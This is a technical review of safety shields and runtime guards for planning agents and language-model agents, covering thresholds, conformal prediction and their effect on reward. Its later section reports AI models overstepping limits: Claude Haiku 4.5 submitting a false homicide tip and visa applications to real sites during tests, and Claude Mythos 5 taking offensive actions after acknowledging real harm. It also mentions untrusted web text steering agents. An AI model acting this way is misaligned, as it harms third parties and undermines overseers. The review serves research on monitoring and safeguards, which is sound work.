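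*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses these sets in a shield that permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. The shield was tested on a small simulated robot, which represented an aircraft steering along a taxiway by camera. The researchers collected 5,500 images, set aside 15% of them to compute the cut-off, and tried coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage led to fewer crashes but also to larger sets, which more often left no action that was safe in every state. Compared with a shield that treated the camera's reading as correct, the robot was more likely to complete its run at 95% coverage, but less likely at the two higher levels because it got stuck so often.

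The 95% coverage is an average over all the situations in the data, so it can fall once a controller acts on the predictions and changes how often each situation occurs. Suppose 90% of the images come from near the centre line, where coverage is 99%, and 10% from near the edge, where it is 59%, giving an average of 95%. If the shielded aircraft spends half its time near the edge, the average drops to 79%, even though the camera works as before. Scarbro and Mangal chose separate error rates for each state partly because those rates don't depend on how often the aircraft visits a state.

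The 2025 conformal paper acknowledges the problem and suggests collecting new data with the shield switched on, computing a new cut-off and repeating, but it leaves open whether this would restore the guarantee. It proves a limit on overall risk only for an agent that sees its state exactly and never gets stuck. This limit compounds the risk of each action, so at 10% per action, the strictest setting in the experiments, it reaches 96% over 30 steps, which rules out very little.

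### A robot among pedestrians

Pedestrians are hard to model, and their behaviour changes over time. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the zero-risk shield that Sheng and colleagues built for the slippery grid to a robot crossing a crowd. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps. The program draws a circle around each predicted position, wide enough to contain the pedestrian's actual position about 95% of the time, and the shield keeps the robot at least half a cell away from every circle.

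The program sets the radius from its 30 most recent prediction errors. It takes the error with rank $\lceil 31(1-m) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $m$ starts near 0.05 and changes after every step:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + 0.0008\,(0.05 - e)$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the pedestrian ended up outside the circle (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). A miss lowers $m$ by 0.00076, which eventually widens the circles, and a hit raises it by 0.00004. One miss therefore cancels out 19 hits, which pushes the long-run share of misses towards 5%. Moss and colleagues' ConstrainedZero adjusts its risk limit in much the same way.

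With these settings, the adjustment is very slow. The rank stays at 30 until $m$ leaves the range from 0.032 to 0.065, which would take more than 350 hits in a row or over 20 misses in quick succession. In practice, the radius is nearly always the largest error of the last 30 steps. In the paper's example, the radius is 0.74 cells for a prediction one step ahead and 1.33 cells for two steps ahead.

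The researchers replayed recorded pedestrian movements from three places, with 100 runs for each setting, and measured the share of time that the robot kept its distance. The target was 95%. These are the results for the largest crowd in each place:

| Recording | Pedestrians | No shield | Shield without circles | Shield with circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
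| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

With smaller crowds included, the shield with circles met the target in all nine settings, and the shield that used the predictions without allowing for errors met it in four. This is good evidence that allowing for prediction errors brings the result closer to the stated limit, at least for this kind of limit.

The limit applies to the share of time the robot spends too close to someone, though, not to the share of runs in which that happens. On a 40-step trip, 5% of the time is two steps. In the GC recording with 200 pedestrians, the robot's closest approach averaged 0.25 cells, half the required distance, so it probably came too close at least once in most runs.

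The guarantee also assumes that the robot observes the pedestrians' current positions exactly and that its particles give a nearly perfect belief about its own position. The second assumption is reasonable here, because the robot can always locate itself to within a block of four cells and has 10,000 particles. A rover with 2,048 particles and eleven rocks is much further from meeting that assumption.

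The method corrects itself only after it has made mistakes, which is the more serious limitation for irreversible actions. A robot that has come too close to a pedestrian can usually keep a greater distance next time, but a limit on the long-run average gives little assurance about an action that an agent takes only once.

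## What a shield does to task reward

A shield can't increase a perfect planner's expected reward. Let $Q(a)$ be the true expected reward of taking action $a$ and then continuing as well as possible. A shield restricts the planner to permitted actions, and the highest $Q$ among those can't exceed the highest $Q$ among all actions. Yet when Mazzi and colleagues compared POMCP with and without their shields in 15 settings, the shielded planner earned more in 14 and the same in the other.

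### How a planner can gain by losing an option

POMCP chooses the action with the highest *estimated* value, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a rover stands on a rock that is 70% likely to be valuable. The penalty for sampling a worthless rock is 10, a check on the spot is exact, the discount factor is 0.95, and the rest of the run is worth 10 points. Sampling at once is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 10 = 13.5$$

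Checking first, and sampling only if the rock turns out to be valuable, is worth

$$0.95\,[\,0.7 \times (10 + 0.95 \times 10) + 0.3 \times 10\,] \approx 15.8$$

A perfect planner checks instead of sampling, so a shield that blocks sampling below 80% doesn't affect it. A quick search whose estimates are off by two or three points will often rate sampling higher. If the shield blocks sampling and the rover checks instead, the rover gains 2.3 points on average.

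The same shield can also lower the reward. If the rover's sensor had failed, its only alternative to sampling would be to drive on, which is worth 10 points, so the shield would lower its reward by 3.5 points. The effect on reward therefore depends on how often the planner is wrong when the shield blocks it, and on what the planner does instead.

### Four experiments with learned shields

For each setting, Mazzi and colleagues ran POMCP without a shield, learned a rule from the trace, and then reran POMCP with the shield. Only three of the 15 settings were correct for their problem. They deliberately mistuned the others, with too low an exploration constant $c$ or, in rocksample, too few particles. The tiger results are averages over 1,000 runs, and the others are averages over 100. The last column is the total gain over all runs divided by the number of blocked actions.

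| Problem | Setting | Return without shield | Return with shield | Blocked actions | Gain per blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | c = 110 (correct) | 3.702 | 3.702 | 0 | – |
| | c = 85 | 3.604 | 3.702 | 4 | 24.5 |
| | c = 65 (printed as 60) | 3.273 | 3.702 | 113 | 3.8 |
| | c = 40 | −4.173 | 3.702 | 647 | 12.2 |
| Rocksample | 16,384 particles | 13.01 | 13.14 | 15 | 0.9 |
| | 8,192 particles | 12.32 | 12.39 | 35 | 0.2 |
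| | 4,096 particles | 10.21 | 11.98 | 135 | 1.3 |
| | 2,048 particles | 8.83 | 10.25 | 237 | 0.6 |
| Speed | c = 103 (correct) | 24.72 | 26.05 | 7 | 19 |
| | c = 90 | 18.03 | 22.68 | 12 | 39 |
| | c = 70 | 4.94 | 8.97 | 51 | 7.9 |
| | c = 50 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 171 | 0.6 |
| Battery | c = 60 (correct) | 46.79 | 48.82 | 6 | 34 |
| | c = 20 | 34.49 | 43.04 | 22 | 39 |
| | c = 5 | 30.29 | 42.52 | 155 | 7.9 |

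In the tiger problem, where the rules determine almost every action, the shielded agent always earned the same reward as the correctly tuned planner. The gain at $c = 85$ totals 98 points over 1,000 runs, about the difference made by avoiding the tiger once. Mazzi and colleagues report this difference as significant. But if the four blocked actions are the only change, at most four pairs of runs differ, and a paired test could barely reach significance even if all four differences were the same size.

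The rocksample shield made a significant difference with 2,048 and 4,096 particles, where it raised the return by 16% and 17%. With 8,192 and 16,384 particles, the planner took few unsafe samples and the return rose by 1% or less. (The article prints the gain at 8,192 particles as 0.05%, but its own figures give about 0.6%.)

The shield also let the rover earn about the same reward in less computing time. With 2,048 particles and a shield, it earned 10.25 in 2.43 seconds per run. With twice as many particles and no shield, it earned 10.21 in 4.12 seconds. The designer first has to spend about four minutes recording 100 runs and learning the rule, 23 seconds of which is the learning. Saving 1.7 seconds per run makes up for this time after about 140 runs. At a fixed number of particles, shielded runs took 8 to 20% longer than unshielded ones, perhaps because the rover needs extra steps when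 the shield doesn't yet let it sample.

Mazzi and colleagues also report relative gains, which can mislead when the starting return is close to zero. In the speed problem, the largest relative gain was 137%, at $c = 50$, but the return rose by less than one point and the change was not significant. The 5% gain at the correct setting was larger in absolute terms. The shield restricted only driving fast, but at $c = 50$ the planner made many of its mistakes at low and medium speed, such as driving slowly along a clear stretch.

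The speed results provide little evidence about the effect of the 5% risk limit. In their 2021 paper, Mazzi and colleagues reported exactly the same returns and counts for a different rule, which had a minimum confidence of 0.9, an extra condition on lightly obstructed segments and no risk limit. Either the two rules led to identical decisions in every run or, more likely, the later article reused the earlier results.

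In the battery problem, the gains were about five or more times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. In rocksample and the speed problem, the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and they were statistically significant only because the test compares matched pairs of runs.

### Did the blocked actions produce the gains?

In rocksample, the measured gains per blocked action range from 0.2 to 1.3 points, which roughly matches a simple estimate. A rover gains 2.3 points before discounting if it checks a rock with a 70% chance of being valuable instead of sampling it. If this happens 20 steps into a run, discounting reduces the gain to about 0.8. The match also supports a penalty of 10 for sampling a worthless rock, because with a penalty of 100, blocking 237 unsafe samples should have raised the return far more than it did.

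Some of the other gains are too large for the blocked actions to explain. In the speed problem at $c = 90$, each blocked fast move corresponds to a gain of 39 points, but even in a segment that is certain to be heavily obstructed, collisions take only 25 points off a fast move on average. In the battery problem at $c = 60$, six blocked actions correspond to a total gain of 203 points, although none of the 100 unshielded runs failed and a needless recharge loses only 5 points.

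Good luck in the shielded runs may explain part of the gain at $c = 90$. The shields may also have intervened more often than the counts indicate, if the researchers counted violations in the original traces, as they seem to have done in rocksample. The evidence from the returns that the shielded planners earned more is therefore stronger than the evidence from the counts about how the shields achieved this.

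### What the experiments did not vary

Every shield restricted the same planner its rule was learned from, with the same parameters and simulator. For rocksample, speed and battery, Mazzi and colleagues say they used one trace of 100 runs to "train and test" the shield. The results don't show how a rule learned on one map or from one planner affects the return on a different map or with a different planner.

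The researchers also didn't vary the threshold. All four rocksample shields had thresholds at or just above the expert's floor of 0.8. If the rest of the run is worth 10 points, the threshold with the highest expected reward is about 0.91, so a stricter shield might have earned more. Running the same planner with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 would show how reward and bad samples change together.

### The price of a threshold: five rocks

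A simple example shows the shape this curve might take. Suppose a rover will pass five rocks, and it assigns them probabilities of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 of being valuable. These probabilities are correct, and the rover can take no more readings. It samples all five rocks unless there is a threshold, in which case it samples only those at or above it. Each valuable rock it samples gives a reward of 10.

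| Threshold | Rocks sampled | Expected bad samples | Expected reward, penalty 10 | Expected reward, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1.25 | 25 | −87.5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.80 | 24 | −48 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.45 | 21 | −19.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.20 | 16 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 9 | 4.5 |

With a penalty of 10, all five rocks are worth sampling because even the lowest confidence is above the break-even point of 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 prevents about one bad sample per trip but lowers the expected reward from 25 to 16. With a penalty of 100, the same threshold raises the expected reward by 85.5 points but leaves it slightly negative, because it still allows the agent to sample the rock at 0.85, which is below the new break-even point of 0.909. Only the threshold of 0.9 makes the expected reward positive.

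Each bad sample that a threshold prevents costs more than the one before. With a penalty of 10, raising the threshold from nothing to 0.6 gives up 1 point and prevents 0.45 of a bad sample, or about 2 points per bad sample prevented. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 gives up 7 points to prevent 0.15 of one, about 47 points each. In general, blocking a rock at confidence $p$ gives up

$$\frac{p\,g}{1-p} - l$$

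points for each bad sample prevented, where $g$ is the gain from a good rock and $l$ the penalty for a bad one. A designer who insists on a threshold of 0.9 is in effect treating a bad sample as a loss of 90 points, whatever the reward function specifies.

In the experiments, a threshold of 0.8 raised the return, although the penalty was probably only 10. The difference is that a rover in the actual rocksample task can check a rock again. Suppose the shield blocks the three rocks below 0.8 and the rover then checks each of them on the spot, which discounts each rock's reward by one step. The three rocks contribute $0.95 \times 10 \times (0.55 + 0.65 + 0.75) \approx 18.5$ points and bring the total to 34.5, compared with 25 for a rover that samples everything without checking. This calculation leaves out the delay to the rest of the trip. A rover that already checks doubtful rocks gains nothing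 from the shield.

### Where the shield acts in the search

Sheng and colleagues measured how shields that permit no risk affect reward. These shields allow only actions that keep the agent in the winning region. They tested the shields on three problems, using grids of various sizes and a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target. In the first, a robot avoids obstacles. In the second, it must also refuel on the way, and in the third, it must not sample a dangerous rock.

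The researchers applied the shields in two ways. *Prior pruning* removes forbidden actions only at the first step of the search, as Mazzi and colleagues' shield does. *On-the-fly backtracking* removes them throughout the simulations. Each figure below is an average over 10 runs. The figures are for shields assembled from smaller models of parts of the problem, the only kind the researchers could compute for every map within an hour.

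| Problem | Return, no shield | Unsafe events, no shield | Return, first step only | Return, throughout the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 6 × 6 | 978.9 | 1.0 | 921.7 | 968.7 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 | 972.0 | 2.0 | 962.9 | 979.8 |
| Obstacles, 9 × 9 | 974.0 | 1.9 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuelling, 6 × 6 | 861.4 | 20.4 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
| Refuelling, 9 × 9 | 741.9 | 40.0 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuelling, 12 × 12 | −199.0 | 192.1 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
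| Three rocks, 6 × 6 | 1,001.1 | 0.7 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| Four rocks, 8 × 8 | 1,013.3 | 0.5 | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Six rocks, 9 × 9 | 1,008.0 | 1.9 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

The shielded runs had no unsafe events at all. Their returns depended heavily on where the shield acted. Shielding throughout the search earned more than shielding only the first step on all nine maps, and more than no shield on six of them. Shielding only the first step beat the unshielded planner on one map. (Some returns exceed 1,000, so the program must also have rewarded something the paper doesn't list, presumably good rocks.)

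With six rocks, the average of −119 means the rover hardly ever reached its target. Sheng and colleagues explain that prior pruning checks safety only at the first step, so the planner may choose actions that look good now but lose more later. For example, a robot might have two routes to its target, a corridor with a dangerous cell and a completely safe detour. The corridor takes 5 steps from its entrance and the detour takes 15.

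If the shield acts only at the first step, the simulations still pass through the dangerous cell, so the corridor looks ten points better than the detour. The robot goes to the entrance, where the shield blocks it. It takes one step back along the detour and plans again. From there, the target is 6 steps away through the corridor and 14 by the detour, so the robot returns to the entrance. It can repeat this until the run ends, losing a point with every step. If the shield also acts inside the simulations, no simulated path goes through the corridor, and the robot takes the detour from the start. It then loses about ten points by avoiding the danger, instead of the whole reward of 1,000.

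On the 12 × 12 refuelling map, by contrast, a shield raised the planner's reward. Without one, the robot apparently ran out of fuel and sat idle for most of each run. The shield inside the search removed the simulated paths that end this way, so the search could find the target.

Even with the shield acting throughout the search, the six-rock return was only 540, about half the unshielded figure. Sheng and colleagues don't explain this loss. The average suggests that the rover missed its target in roughly half of the 10 runs. One possible reason is that a shield assembled from parts may have a smaller winning region than a shield for the whole map, so it can block safe moves. The unshielded rover averaged 1.9 bad rocks per run, at a penalty of 20 points each, so the shield lowered the return by 468 points to prevent a loss of 38. A designer would accept this only if a bad rock were far worse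 than its penalty indicates.

In 2021, Mazzi and colleagues left shielding later actions in the simulation to future work. A confidence threshold would require estimating the belief at every node of the tree. With 2,048 simulations spread evenly over the rover's 16 actions, each first action gets 128 simulations and each second action about 8. An 80% confidence estimated from 8 particles is typically off by 14 percentage points. A designer could shield only the first few steps. Sheng and colleagues did this for the robot among pedestrians, whose shield covers only the three predicted steps.

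### A small risk that was worth taking

Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, built a zero-risk shield for vehicles that must reach a goal without running out of energy. The shield applies at every step of POMCP's search, including the random actions at the end of each simulation. They proved that with enough simulations, the planner almost certainly chooses an action that the best safe policy would choose, up to the planning horizon. Any remaining loss of reward then comes from the safety requirement itself.

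In most of the tests, safety and reward improved together. On a 20 × 20 grid, an underwater vehicle without a shield kept its energy supply in 6% of runs and reached its goal in 5%. With the shield, these figures rose to 100% and 87%. The unshielded planner was a weak baseline, though, because it did not track the vehicle's energy level.

An electric car driving through Manhattan was the exception. With the shield, the car kept its charge in 100% of runs instead of 99%, but reached its goal in time in only 50% instead of 56%. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the car can take a quick route with a small risk of running out of charge, and the shield forces it onto a slower one. This is plausible, but with 100 runs each, a difference of six percentage points could easily be chance.

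### Agents that learn alongside a shield

A learning agent can have the same problem as a planner that ignores its shield during search. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a policy that ignores its safety filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, which the filter then has to override. But the paper proves that an agent trained with the filter in place can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints built in.

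*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment for this reason. Because the agent experiences the overrides during training, it learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. However, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that the agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

Another way to inform the agent is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever the shield intervenes. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tried this with a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position. Averaged over five learning algorithms, agents trained with the penalty had the fewest interventions and the highest reward, exceeding that of unshielded agents. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other tasks an agent might learn to avoid the penalty while neglecting the task.

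### Choosing how strict to be

If a planner is already good, a stricter shield mostly removes useful actions. In the tiger problem, a zero-risk shield permits only listening, so the agent loses 8.0 points over 10 steps with a discount factor of 0.95. The worst unshielded planner lost only 4.2 points. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a general trade-off between risk and reward, in which low-risk policies may bring little reward.

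Heck and colleagues varied the limit but measured the share of an agent's choices that the shield allowed, not the reward. In their drone test, one agent had learned to maximise reward without regard for safety. A shield built from a log of past choices allowed 22% of this agent's choices when the limit on total risk was 1%, 26% at 5% and 66% at 20%. The shield allowed 83% of a more cautious agent's choices even at the 1% limit. The same limit can therefore interfere much more with one agent than with another, so a designer should test it with the agent that will use it.

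A single limit also doesn't account for how much the agent could gain. *Vulcan* (2018) argues that mission designers accept a higher probability of failure when the reward is larger, but that each further increase in reward justifies less extra risk. In the rover example, with a penalty of 100, the break-even confidence is 0.909 for a rock worth 10 and 0.5 for a rock worth 100. A fixed threshold of 0.9 applies equally to both rocks, so it blocks many worthwhile samples of the second. The fixed threshold is still right if the designer can't accept more than a 10% risk of a bad sample, however large the reward.

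### Choosing the fallback and the actions to cover

The action that replaces a blocked one can affect reward as much as the block does. A blocked rover usually gains reward if it checks a doubtful rock instead, but may lose reward if it abandons the rock. Krasowski and colleagues compared two replacements on the quadrotor: a random safe action and the safe action closest to the agent's choice. The closest action changes the agent's decision least, but the random one produced higher average reward and fewer later interventions. This is probably because the closest safe action lies on the edge of the safe set and often leaves very few safe actions at the next step.

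A designer can also write a specific fallback, such as listening in the tiger problem. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy management in which a purpose-built fallback led to better performance than random safe actions. But if the shield uses the fallback too often, the agent may never finish its task. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of an automated car that stands at the side of the road forever.

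The last choice is which actions and situations the shield should cover. Rules for every action can correct every kind of mistake, as they did in the tiger problem, but the rules must be right because they leave the planner little chance to do better. A rule for one dangerous action leaves the planner free elsewhere but doesn't correct its other mistakes. The speed planner at $c = 50$ still earned only 1.64 with its shield, compared with about 25 for the correctly tuned planner without one.

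Shielding only a few important situations may bring most of the benefit. Jansen and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse by shielding an agent only at the aisle crossings closest to the exit, varying the number from two to eight. The agent's score rose as they added crossings, but shielding still more places had very little effect.

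## Learned rules and confidence thresholds for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model reads an instruction, proposes a tool call, reads the result and proposes the next call. Most of these calls are easy to undo, but deleting data, sending a message or making a payment usually is not.

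The rover had 16 possible actions, and a shield could test each one before every step. A language model writes its actions as text, so nobody can list them all in advance, and a shield normally checks a call after the model proposes it. The planner also kept a probability for every hidden state, which a rule could compare with a threshold such as 0.9, but a language model keeps no such table of probabilities.

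The missing belief also makes it harder to judge a single action. A planner's belief summarizes the relevant history, but a rule that checks only a language model's current call has no such summary. Reading a confidential file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but sending the email just after reading the file may not be. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites this lack of history as the reason for studying rules that cover a whole run.

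*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists four differences between language-model agents and the programs that ordinary monitors were built for. The judgement of whether a rule applies can be wrong, effects outside the program may be irreversible, actions can carry unlimited data, and untrusted text can steer what the agent proposes. The last has no counterpart in rocksample, where sensor noise misleads the rover only at random, whereas the author of a web page can choose words that mislead an agent.

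### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police learned of the tip from Anthropic in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

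Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the impact of the known cases as minimal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests sent 20 visa applications through a US government website, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when they were discovered.

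A confidence threshold would have helped only if it had applied to the probability that the tip was true. The model had no evidence that the tip was true, but it may well have been almost certain that sending the form would complete its example task. A good outcome for the rover always means that the rock is valuable, whereas for an agent with a browser, someone has to define a good outcome separately for each kind of action.

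In this case, it would have been enough to require a person's approval before the agent submitted any form to a real organisation during a test, a rule that needs no probability. Prokerala reports that Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access during testing, which removes a whole class of actions.

### AgentSpec: rules that people write

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presented a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger event, a condition to check and a response. In the main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Any transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The other possible responses are to stop the task, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. The conditions are short functions that return true or false, so the rules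 contain no probabilities.

The researchers tested a programming agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 of each of 25 kinds. The agent wrote a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged no programs for two kinds of instruction, but those programs did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those two kinds, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's figure of "over 90%". Most of the remaining misses were programs that leak information indirectly, of which the rules flagged only 3 of 25.

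The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about 17%, to be harmless. All 58 came from four kinds of instruction, such as listing sensitive files or monitoring the system, and every program flagged under those four kinds was harmless. The needless interruptions therefore came from a few poorly targeted rules rather than from general strictness, so a designer could rewrite those rules without loosening the rest.

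In a second test, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. With the rules on, it carried out none of them, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test gives little evidence of how well the rules would handle unforeseen dangers.

They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules from labelled examples of dangerous tasks, because a planner's traces lack such negative examples. On new household tasks, about 96% of the actions these rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous actions, while the handwritten rules had caught all of them.

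### ShieldAgent: rules from policy documents

Many organisations already have handbooks and regulations that state what an agent may not do. Chen, Kang and Li (2025) built *ShieldAgent*, a guard that extracts its rules from such documents. A language model first picks out the individual policies and translates each into a logical formula made of yes-or-no statements, such as "the user has confirmed the deletion". It then splits vague rules, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the action they concern, and people can review the result.

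At run time, the guard looks up the rules for the proposed action and uses search tools and other models to decide which statements are true. A program then checks the formulas. The logic is exact, but it can't correct a mistake about whether the user has confirmed.

The extracted rules are sometimes inaccurate, so the guard gives each a weight, which it learns from runs labelled safe or unsafe. Let $S_1$ be the total weight of the rules that hold if the agent takes the action, and $S_0$ the total if it does not. If we consider only these two possibilities, the model's probability for taking the action is

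$$P_1 = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_0}}$$

and the guard permits the action if $P_1 - P_0 \ge \epsilon$, where $P_0 = 1 - P_1$ and the designer chooses $\epsilon$. Suppose that deleting a project would satisfy a rule about following instructions, with weight 0.5, but break a rule about getting confirmation first, with weight 2. Then $P_1$ is about 0.18 and $P_0$ about 0.82. The difference is −0.64, so with $\epsilon = 0$ the guard blocks the deletion.

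The 0.18 scores how well the action fits the rules, and doesn't mean the deletion has an 82% chance of doing harm. Chen and colleagues compare the two cases because the absolute value is usually unstable, and a fixed threshold on it could cause many false alarms. Jansen and colleagues' relative shield also compares an action with the alternatives, but it compares real risks.

The researchers tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of web agents, including some in which they had attacked the agent to make it break a policy. It judged about 91% of the runs correctly and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. A language model that checked every rule in turn and flagged a run for any violation was 82% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Weighting the rules probably helped ShieldAgent, though it also had better tools for checking facts.

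ShieldAgent's effect on task completion is unknown. In a live test on six websites, Chen and colleagues measured the share of *completed* tasks that complied with policy. On the code-hosting site GitLab, ShieldAgent raised this share from 23% to 51%. A guard could get the same result just by stopping noncompliant tasks, without correcting any. If an agent completes 100 tasks and 23 comply, stopping 55 of the others leaves 45 completed tasks, of which 51% comply. Even with the guard on, about half of the tasks completed on GitLab still broke a policy.

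### ProbGuard: a risk threshold learned from traces

The guard most like the planner shields is the one that Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *ProbGuard*, an updated version of a system called Pro2Guard. It learns from traces of the agent's own runs, and it has a threshold on a probability. It works as follows:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no features and says which combinations are unsafe. For a household robot, they might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long.
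2. The program records 30 runs of each task and counts how often each combination follows each other one. If a state occurs 184 times and the stove comes on next in 31 of them, the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 17%.
3. For the household robot, it adds 1 to the count of every change that is possible in principle, so that a change missing from the traces doesn't get a probability of zero.
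4. During a run, it computes the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state from its present one, and intervenes if this is below a threshold $\theta$.

Suppose the stove is on and the robot has left the kitchen. At each step, it returns and turns the stove off with probability 0.6, stays away with probability 0.3, and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. The chance $r$ that it eventually exceeds the limit satisfies $r = 0.1 + 0.3\,r$, so $r$ is about 0.14 and the chance of staying safe is about 0.86. This is below a threshold of 0.9, so the program intervenes while the robot still has time to go back.

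The researchers tested two interventions on a simulated household robot run by the model GPT-4o-mini. One stops the task. The other adds a warning to the model's instructions and lets the model choose again, so this intervention is advice rather than a shield.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% |
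| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the published figures. It is zero without a guard, so each run apparently counted as either unsafe or completed, but not both.

As with the five-rock rover, preventing each unsafe run means losing more completed tasks as the threshold rises. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lost one completed task for each unsafe run prevented. The loss was 1.3 tasks from 0.5 to 0.7, and 3.8 from 0.7 to 0.9. The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe behaviour, largely because the robot hardly ever finished a task.

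Warning the robot lost far fewer completed tasks than stopping it did, at 0.44 for each unsafe run prevented. After a warning, the robot can turn off the stove and continue its task, which it can't do once stopped. What happened after an intervention mattered more here than the threshold. But with warnings alone, one run in seven was still unsafe, which may be too many when the harm is permanent.

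The researchers also tried the method on self-driving software that contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe drives, but in three of the seven dangerous scenarios it gave less than a second of warning before the violation. At 0.7, the earliest warning came almost 39 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so an alarm at that setting could not be used to tell dangerous drives from safe ones.

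### What can stand in for a belief

The most obvious substitute for a belief is the model's own stated confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents consistently overestimated their chance of completing a task. Some predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. With estimates like these, a confidence threshold of 0.75 would let through mostly failures.

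A language model can state a risk accurately without changing what it does. In an assessment of earlier incidents, Anthropic edited the transcript of a cybersecurity exercise to make it clearer that the systems involved were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. A planner uses its belief to choose an action, but a language model's stated belief is just more text. A separate program therefore has to enforce any threshold on it.

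A second substitute is agreement among repeated answers. The program prompts the model for its next action ten times and, if nine answers match, uses 0.9 as the confidence. This measures consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. ProbGuard tested a household robot at the setting that makes a model's answers vary least, so repeated answers would nearly always have matched, yet 41% of the robot's unguarded runs were unsafe. The rover had the same problem when a shadow on a rock spoiled every reading in the same way.

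The third option is a separate risk estimator, such as ProbGuard's. The table above allows a rough check of its calibration. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard stops a run only when it estimates the chance of an unsafe outcome at above 70%. It stopped 21.9% of runs, while unsafe runs fell by 11.5 percentage points and completed runs by 10.4. If the stopped runs would otherwise have ended as they did without the guard, only about 52% of them would have been unsafe, so the estimator overestimated the risk at this setting.

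ProbGuard also separated unsafe runs from safe ones only moderately well. Of the runs it stopped, 52% were unsafe, compared with 41% expected from stopping runs at random.

The small number of traces is a likely reason. ProbGuard calculates that estimating the household robot's probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes between 530 and about 100,000 traces, but it uses 30 per task. The added counts may also contribute. If a state occurs 20 times in the traces, has three possible successors and never leads to the unsafe one, the program still gives that step a probability of 1/23, or about 4%. The estimated risk grows as an agent passes through many such states, even though the traces never showed those unsafe steps.

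*DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the hand-chosen features with a neural network that predicts how dangerous the coming steps are. In a live test it reached a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of task utility. This seems a better trade-off than ProbGuard achieved by stopping its robot, at any threshold, but the two tests used different tasks and measures, so we can't rank the methods by these figures.

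### Asking a person

When an agent isn't confident enough to act, it can ask someone for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describes KnowNo, an early robot system that does this. A language model writes several possible next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps every step above a cut-off, which it sets by conformal prediction from labelled examples. The robot acts if only one step remains and asks for help if several do.

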